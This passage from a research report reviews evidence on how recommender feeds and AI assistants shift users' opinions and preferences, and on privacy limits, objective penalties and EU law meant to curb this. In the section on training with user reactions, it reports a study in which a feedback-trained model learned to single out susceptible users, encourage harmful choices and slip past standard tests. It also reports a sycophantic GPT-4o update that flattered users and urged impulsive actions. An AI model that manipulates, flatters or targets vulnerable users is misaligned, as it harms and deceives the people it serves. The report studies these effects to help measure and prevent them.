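No method of personalization added more than 1 point. The pooled experiments were precise enough to reliably detect an average benefit of about 0.3 points or more.

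The method in the fourth row is a form of system identification applied to the whole population. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's belief. At every turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change. This helped proprietary models less, adding about 0.6 points.

Some earlier results seem to favour personalization. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4, given personal information, had 81.2% higher odds of persuading than human debaters who had none. Both the persuader and the information differed in that comparison, so it does not isolate the effect of the information. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews the wider literature and reports mixed results. Messages matched to personality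 or values can persuade better than generic ones, but other large studies find little benefit over a strong generic prompt.

Asking questions may not help much with persuasion either. In the 2025 experiments, models told to use "deep canvassing", which relies on open questions and sympathetic listening, persuaded people less than models given the basic prompt. This is only weak evidence about questions meant to learn about a user over many conversations.

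Knowledge about individuals may still be useful, for two reasons. First, the model without personal details still read every reply and could adjust to it, so the 0.43 points measure only the value of knowing something in advance. Second, the personal details described the person's traits and opinions but did not include which arguments had worked on that person before. Identifying how an individual responds would require that record.

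Building that record could take a long time. Suppose one style of argument moves a particular person 2.3 points further than another, and that the shift varies by 10 points between conversations for other reasons. (The 10 is a guess.) By the standard used for the toy feed, finding out which style works better takes

2 × (2.8 × 10 / 2.3)² ≈ 296

conversations in each style, or nearly ten months at two a day. A chat log can reveal somebody's country in a few dozen messages and still contain far too little data to show how that person responds to persuasion. A company that pools its users' conversations can learn the average response much sooner.

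### How long the effects last

In a follow-up one month after the first of the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. If the effect faded exponentially, as in the toy model, the time constant would be about a month, and less than 1% would remain after five months.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran a longer follow-up of the contest with human experts. They contacted 2,782 people again after five to ten months, and the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). About 14% of the original effect remained, far more than if it had decayed with a time constant of one month. The two projects used different models and issues, but the figures suggest that most of the change fades within weeks and a small part lasts much longer. In a separate test, a model had persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to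 charity, but the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

A change in disposition may fade more slowly than a change of opinion on one issue. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that a dialogue with an AI raised a measure of people's willingness to admit they might be wrong by 0.41 standard deviations, and that the effect was just as large after 14 days. Two weeks is a short test, though, because an effect that fades over several months would also shrink little in that time.

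### Training on users' reactions

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told models what to argue for. A model can also learn to influence people without such instructions if developers train it on users' reactions. In an early demonstration, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful temptations, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, the model learned to recognize those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else ordinary advice.

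The researchers made susceptible users fairly easy to recognize by hinting in their background stories that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. But nobody told the model that these hints mattered or built a profile for it to use. Standard tests often failed to flag the resulting models. Using another language model to filter the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

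On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes that may have contributed. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

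Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users looked good, so OpenAI released it. The company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Testing can select for influence, as the earlier example of the two woodworking rankers shows, and here it approved a model that pleased people at the time. The episode is good evidence that users' ratings can help push a deployed assistant in a direction its developer did not intend. OpenAI's account does not cover whether users' preferences changed, so the episode isn't evidence that they did.

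Newer studies suggest that giving a model information about the user can make it more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models often agreed more with a user when they had a memory profile of that user, although Llama 4 Scout did not. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), ChatGPT's answers shifted toward the political views implied by the memory and settings of invented users.

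An assistant that shifts its answers toward the user's views resembles the toy feed that polarized users by always showing them clips from the side they already leaned toward. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which one conversation with a sycophantic model made people's political views more extreme.

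### Weeks of conversation

Three randomized trials lasting days or weeks have varied an assistant's behaviour. The longest is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At the relationship-seeking end, it joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a bond. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

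In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. But people who used relationship-seeking models reported 6 points more sadness about conversations ending, and after the month their desire for future AI companionship was 5.8 points higher. Moderately warm models had the largest effects, and the warmest put some people off. A single conversation had no detectable effect on desire for AI companionship a month later. Relationship-seeking models did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

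The question about wanting AI companionship in the future comes closest to measuring a preference shift, because it concerned AI companions in general and the researchers adjusted for people's answers before the trial. A change of belief could still explain some of the result. Relationship-seeking models remained more engaging throughout, so the people who used them had more reason to think an AI would be enjoyable company. The researchers asked again at the end of the month, so we don't know whether the wish lasted after the conversations stopped.

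Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. That figure means little by itself, because random changes in the two ratings alone would produce this pattern in about a quarter of people. The comparison between groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one additional person showed the pattern.

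Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults, who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or with no AI. People generally preferred advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale among those who used the sycophantic version than among those who used the neutral one. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with others.

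The advice result is weaker evidence of a preference shift than the companionship result, because each person rated the particular chatbot they had used. Someone whose preferences hadn't changed might still want more advice from a more pleasant chatbot. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of 500 people who tried all three versions chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to.

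The third trial directly tested the effect of giving a model information about the user. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a model about their relationships for five days. One version of the model had summaries of the earlier conversations, another had a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third had neither. People grew closer to the model with each session (by about 0.19 standard deviations), but personalization made no detectable difference to this or to most other outcomes. The rate at which people revealed personal information did seem to grow faster when the model had the summaries, so this kind of memory might help a system learn even if it doesn't help it steer. Memory also had little effect in the four-week trial, except that it made the AI seem somewhat more like a friend and more conscious.

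### Are assistants the stronger steerers?

An assistant told to persuade can change an opinion or a choice more in one conversation than any feed in the previous section did in weeks. The slanted video menus, for example, hardly moved most people's attitudes. But those menus only offered videos, whereas the persuasive models argued for a position with paid participants. A fair comparison would need a recommender optimized to change the same opinions. Outside the laboratory, people also choose what to ask an assistant, and few may want to spend nine minutes hearing arguments for a policy they oppose.

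The small effects that remain after several months don't settle the question either, because they follow brief experiments, and people may use an assistant for years. In the four-week trial, repeated conversations increased the wish for AI companionship, but a single conversation had no detectable effect. It is unclear whether repeated persuasion also has a cumulative effect, since people might run out of new arguments to hear or learn to discount the source.

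As with feeds, a small average effect of personalization could hide a large effect on a few susceptible people. The simulations by Williams and colleagues suggest that training on feedback could teach a model to identify such people if their messages showed that they were susceptible. To check for a hidden effect, researchers would need to use one set of conversations to identify the people who seem most susceptible, then test personalized arguments on those same people in another set.

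## Would limits on what the system can observe protect users?

Limits on observation would mainly protect users from a system that can learn how a person responds only from that person's own data. They would do little against a system that already has a model of how people respond on average, and they can hide harm from the people trying to prevent it. Users can also limit what a system learns by changing how they click, and regulators can restrict what a system optimizes instead of what it observes.

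### Fewer, coarser and noisier signals

A regulator could require a feed to record fewer responses, record them less precisely or add noise to them. This table shows how many interactions the toy feed would then need to detect the effect of its strongest clip on one user, using each of the three methods from the section on learning speed.

| What the feed gets | Random clips, next reading only | Random clips, decay rate known | One clip held |
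|---|---|---|---|
| Every reading, noise of 0.2 | 3,140 | 124 | 23 |
| Every reading, noise of 0.4 | 12,540 | 500 | 40 |
| One reading in ten | 31,400 | 1,240 | 60 |
| Only whether each reading is above the user's ordinary level | 4,930 | 195 | 29 |

With random clips, doubling the noise quadruples the data needed, because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of readings. At 50 clips a day, the slowest method would go from 63 days to 251, which is too long if the user leaves after 90. Holding one clip is much less sensitive to all of these limits, because the effect builds up and later readings show more of it.

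Reducing each reading to a yes or no hinders the feed surprisingly little, but rare signals are much less useful. If a "like" appears on only 1% of occasions, the feed needs about 14 times as many interactions as it would with full readings.

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical standard for adding noise. A procedure meets it at level ε if changing one piece of data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. For example, a phone could report each yes-or-no reading truthfully 73% of the time and falsely 27%. The ratio of these probabilities is about e, so this protects each reading with ε = 1. The feed would then need about 910 interactions, or 18 evenings, instead of 195 interactions.

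That guarantee covers only one reading, and protection weakens as readings accumulate. Similarly, Li, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Preserving Topology Privacy of Network Systems by Feedback* that an observer who watches a network for long enough may still identify it accurately through added noise. By the simplest accounting, protecting an evening of 50 clips with ε = 1 would leave each reading an ε of only 0.02. The feed would then need nearly two million interactions with one user, or 107 years. But if a million users watched random clips under the same protection, their pooled readings would reveal the average push in about an hour.

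A short memory also stops a feed from building a record of one person, but it doesn't undo earlier steering. After 50 strong clips, the user's interest is 0.32 whether or not the platform deletes its records. Steering also doesn't require much memory. Suppose the feed stores only its latest reading, and shows the strongest clip if that reading is below 0.3 and an unrelated clip otherwise. The user's interest settles at about 0.275, or about 0.267 if the noise doubles.

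### Hiding chosen parts of the state

*Privacy-Aware State Estimation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective method for a sensor that sends measurements to a legitimate recipient while an eavesdropper listens. Encrypting everything takes a lot of computation, so the sensor first recombines the measurements to concentrate the sensitive information in a few numbers, then encrypts only those. The recipient has the key, so encryption doesn't make its estimates less accurate.

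Making the eavesdropper's total error large isn't enough to protect users. If the errors about two interests are k and −k, both grow with k, but the eavesdropper still knows the sum of the interests exactly. Hu and colleagues therefore choose a direction to hide, such as one interest or a weighted sum of several. They prove that the eavesdropper's error in that direction grows without limit if and only if the part of that direction that doesn't fade on its own can't be worked out from the unencrypted numbers.

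Limits on observation would protect a feed's users much less. The toy user's interest fades, so the error in an estimate of it can't grow without limit. If the interest wanders by 0.02 per step, a feed that has an accurate model of the dynamics and receives every reading has a typical error of 0.056. With no readings, its typical error is still only 0.10, and it can predict that 50 strong clips will raise the interest by about 0.32.

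The method also doesn't protect users from the platform, which is normally the recipient with the key. Users' own devices would have to keep the key and choose the clips without reporting back to the platform. Someone would also have to know which combination of measurements represents the information worth hiding.

### A ban on experiments

A ban on randomization wouldn't reliably stop platforms from learning how their feeds affect users. Without randomization, a platform whose feed reacts to users may be unable to separate the feed's effect from users' existing interests. But Cheng and colleagues show that outside shocks, such as news events, can reveal the effect of recommendations even when a fixed algorithm chooses them. They developed the method for outsiders, and platforms could use it too because they have the same logs.

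Deciding what counts as an experiment would also be hard. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to get users to go to bed by boosting videos between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities encouraged them to rest. Compared with a randomly chosen control group, users who got the boost increased their late-night use by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and their use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

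Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender then showed these users more such content. On this account, the system learned to exploit the users' existing tastes rather than changing them. A ban on deliberate tests on users would probably not have covered a campaign for better sleep, but it could have prevented the use of the control group that revealed the problem.

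### What these limits leave untouched

A platform can still steer someone who hides all their responses, because they resemble other people. This is the broadcast steering described earlier. Suppose the platform has learned from others that the average push is 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.003 between people. To bring a user it cannot observe to 0.3, it shows clips of strength 0.6. About two thirds of such users would end up between 0.21 and 0.39.

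A more serious objection is that limits on observation can hide side effects, as in the earlier example of clips that make users dissatisfied with their tools. If another kind of clip raised interest equally without causing dissatisfaction, designers could use a survey question to detect the problem and switch clips without reducing viewing. A rule that banned the survey but still allowed the system to record watch times would make users worse off.

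Limiting what a system can observe can stop it from learning how one unusual person responds. It can also stop the system from recognizing people who are easy to exploit, if the hidden signals are the ones that identify them. It weakens steering that depends on tracking a person closely, such as keeping each message slightly ahead of their current opinion. But it doesn't stop steering based on average responses, and it makes accidental harm more likely. The most useful limits would therefore restrict who can use sensitive data, and for what, while letting designers and auditors measure side effects.

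### What users can do

Many people already try to control what a recommender learns about them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people listen to songs on a custom music player. Some participants read that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes, and others read that it mainly used listening time. The first group rated 11.7 songs on average and the second rated 6.4, although the description did not affect which songs the player offered.

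People who expected personal recommendations at the end also gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than people who thought the study was about musical taste in general. They skipped through songs faster, apparently to give the algorithm more feedback. But the description of the algorithm changed behaviour about as much among people who expected no recommendations, so some participants may have been cooperating with the study instead of trying to improve their own recommendations. Cen and colleagues reply that clicks on the player's other controls also increased when people expected recommendations, though the instructions never mentioned those clicks.

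About 47% of participants described doing something similar on their own apps. This figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Some people wanted to help the algorithm. One hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a like to get more punk. Others used private browsing or several accounts, or held back likes so that an app wouldn't pigeonhole them. In a survey of 100 people for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 32 said they had clicked or avoided clicking to influence what other people saw.

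Whether such tactics protect people depends on the system's goal. Suppose a user watches woodworking clips but holds back half of their likes, so the feed measures half of their real interest. A feed that matches clips to measured interest will show weaker clips. But the earlier feed, which shows its strongest clip whenever the average of its last 20 readings is below 0.3, will show that clip more often, and the user's real interest will rise to about 0.47.

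Ignoring the clips altogether works better. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model a user who becomes less likely to click each time their opinion is too far from where it started. If the recommendations and the opinions of the user's friends are far enough from that starting point, the user's chance of clicking falls to zero over time, and the recommendations lose their direct influence.

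Someone who stops clicking on recommendations is still influenced by friends who click. For example, suppose everyone starts with an opinion of 0 and the feed always recommends 1. Each person's new opinion depends on their starting opinion with a weight of 0.4, their friends' opinions with a weight of 0.3 and, if they click, the recommendation with a weight of 0.3. People who always click end up at 0.43. Someone who stops clicking but whose friends continue ends up at 0.18.

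The model assumes that people notice their opinions drifting and remember where they started, which may be hard when the change is slow. It also assumes that a recommendation the user doesn't click, such as a headline seen in passing, has no effect. A user who follows this policy also resists changes they might have welcomed, such as those that come from learning something.

Strategic clicks mislead a platform that treats them as signs of taste. Cen and colleagues point out that users may give a new algorithm more likes to correct its bad suggestions. A company that compared algorithms by counting likes would then keep the worse one. But clicks meant to improve the suggestions do train the system, and if these tactics are common, a platform with enough data could learn to interpret them.

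### Penalizing shifts in preferences

Designers can instead change what the system tries to maximize. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues propose forecasting before deployment how a recommender would change its users' preferences, then penalizing changes outside a region the designers consider safe.

Their method starts with logs of which items users saw and which they chose. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from their history. A fixed formula then turns those preferences into probabilities of choosing each item on the next menu, and training adjusts the network so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices users actually made. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it pick a menu, simulate the user's choice, add that choice to the history and repeat.

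The penalized objective uses two kinds of preference shift that are considered safe: no change from the user's initial preferences, and the change that would occur if the user saw random items. For each, a recommender scores well if the items users choose would also have appealed to them under the safe preferences. The objective adds these two scores to ordinary engagement, with equal weights.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. Some preferences made choices more predictable, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving users toward those preferences. The table gives average scores over ten interactions, judged by three versions of the user's preferences.

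| Recommender | Current | Initial | After random items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.7 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.3 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.9 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.1 |

Without a penalty, planning ahead raised engagement but led people to choose items they would not initially have enjoyed. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company might disagree. The penalized systems achieved higher totals partly because they were trained to maximize that total.

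These recommenders trained on the true simulated users, which no real platform could do. When the researchers trained them on the model learned from logs instead, the penalty still raised the total, from 3.4 to 15.5. But the learned model made large errors. It estimated the "after random items" score for the long-term recommender without a penalty at 2.05, when the true value was −1.09. It still ranked that recommender below the penalized one, so it may be better for comparing systems than for certifying one as safe.

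The proposal's main weakness is its safe region. Random items poorly represent life without a recommender, and staying close to initial preferences can penalize changes that people would welcome. The method also needs a correct formula for how preferences lead to choices, though it tolerated some error in the simulation. The designers need detailed logs to estimate the shifts, so strict limits on observation could make this safeguard impossible. The algorithm for keeping preferences fixed in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* similarly has to learn enough about the user's initial preferences from their ratings.

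### Removing the incentive

Designers can also try to remove the incentive to change people without deciding which changes are bad. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and its desired state is hard to specify, as may be true of political beliefs. The proposed system gets no credit for rewards it gains by changing the delicate part, because it scores each plan as if that part had developed as it would under some default behaviour.

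In the earlier example with two clips, showing woodworking twice earned 1 minute and then 6, because the first clip changed the user's taste, while cooking earned 3 minutes each time. A path-specific objective scores the second woodworking clip as if the taste had not changed, so the woodworking plan gets 1 + 1 = 2, the cooking plan gets 3 + 3 = 6, and the system shows cooking. If a friend got the user interested in woodworking, the system could still respond to the new taste.

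Farquhar and colleagues tested this method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, where it slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy but did not stop it. The method's main weakness is that a system with no incentive to change people may still change them as a side effect. The toy feed that matched clips to users' current lean also polarized them without any target for their views, so removing an incentive would not have stopped it. Experiments alone also can't determine how much reward came through the delicate part, except for effects one step ahead, so designers need further assumptions or a simulator.

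Limiting how far ahead a system plans is simpler, but myopic systems can still influence people, and it can be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In their 2024 work on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues point out that many recommenders choose one item at a time to maximize a predicted long-term measure. With repeated retraining, such a system can end up with the same policy as one that plans ahead.

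Suppose a feed shows two clips per session and picks each one to maximize the predicted minutes watched from then until the session ends. In its early logs, sessions that start with woodworking usually continue with cooking and total 4 minutes, while those that start with cooking total 6, so the feed starts with cooking. But a few sessions have two woodworking clips in a row, and from these the feed learns to follow woodworking with woodworking. In the next round of logs, sessions that start with woodworking total 7 minutes, so the feed switches to starting with woodworking. Real data are messier, and the process may not get this far, but an auditor should ask for the longest period covered by any measure the system predicts.

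*MONA* (2025) proposes that a system optimize only one step ahead, while an overseer judges how useful each action will be later. The system maximizes the immediate reward and the overseer's judgement together, so it has no reason to pursue a long plan whose steps the overseer wouldn't approve. This protection is only as good as the overseer's foresight. If a company replaced the overseer with a prediction of how long users will stay, the system would again have an incentive to steer users' preferences.

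### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate people. Users can choose this limit on observation, which can stop a feed from adapting to them individually. But a feed that shows everybody the same items can still steer their preferences. Many people also stay with the default, as most participants in the experiment on X's algorithm had.

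The same law requires these platforms to assess and reduce risks their systems create. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately done this for "rabbit holes". The concern is that the feed repeatedly recommends similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. Regulators can count such sequences without showing that anyone's preferences changed.

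Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to make a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A separate provision covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances. A feed that slowly gives people a new taste by showing them accurate, appealing videos would probably not meet these conditions.

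The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would cover more commercial practices. It would ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cases the Commission handles itself, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on it, and it would apply 12 months after entering into force. The proposal counts continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026). The law could therefore apply to a feed that keeps people watching without selling them anything.

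The proposal mostly requires an off switch for autoplay, endless scrolling and similar features. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that this leaves users to protect themselves, and compares it to cookie banners. The Commission considered turning such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. The objection seems right about steering, because turning off autoplay doesn't change what the ranking rule optimizes.

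### What a regulator would have to measure

These laws are mainly about behaviour, decisions and exposure, so a regulator could enforce much of them without measuring preferences. To find out whether a platform steers what people want, the regulator would need more than a log of clicks. Cheng and colleagues' method could estimate how recommendations change consumption at the next step, if the data contain suitable shocks. The regulator would also need to know how the effect builds up, how much of it lasts, and whether it reflects a change in behaviour, belief or preference.

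A volunteer panel could supply this, using surveys and mixed menus as in the hobby experiment proposed earlier. The regulator would randomly assign people to the platform's normal feed, a feed without profiling, or a feed built on average responses. If the feed built on average responses had as large an effect as the normal feed, privacy rules would do little to reduce that effect.

The regulator would have to survey people more than once, because a shift of 0.12 standard deviations after seven weeks could be nearly complete or still growing. After six months, the shift would still be about 0.12 if its time constant is two weeks, but about 0.37 if its time constant is a year. The regulator could usually distinguish these cases with a second survey at six months of about 500 people, split between the normal feed and the one without profiling.

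The regulator would also need access to the measures the company uses to train its rankers and choose between them, because those measures determine which kinds of influence the system is rewarded for.
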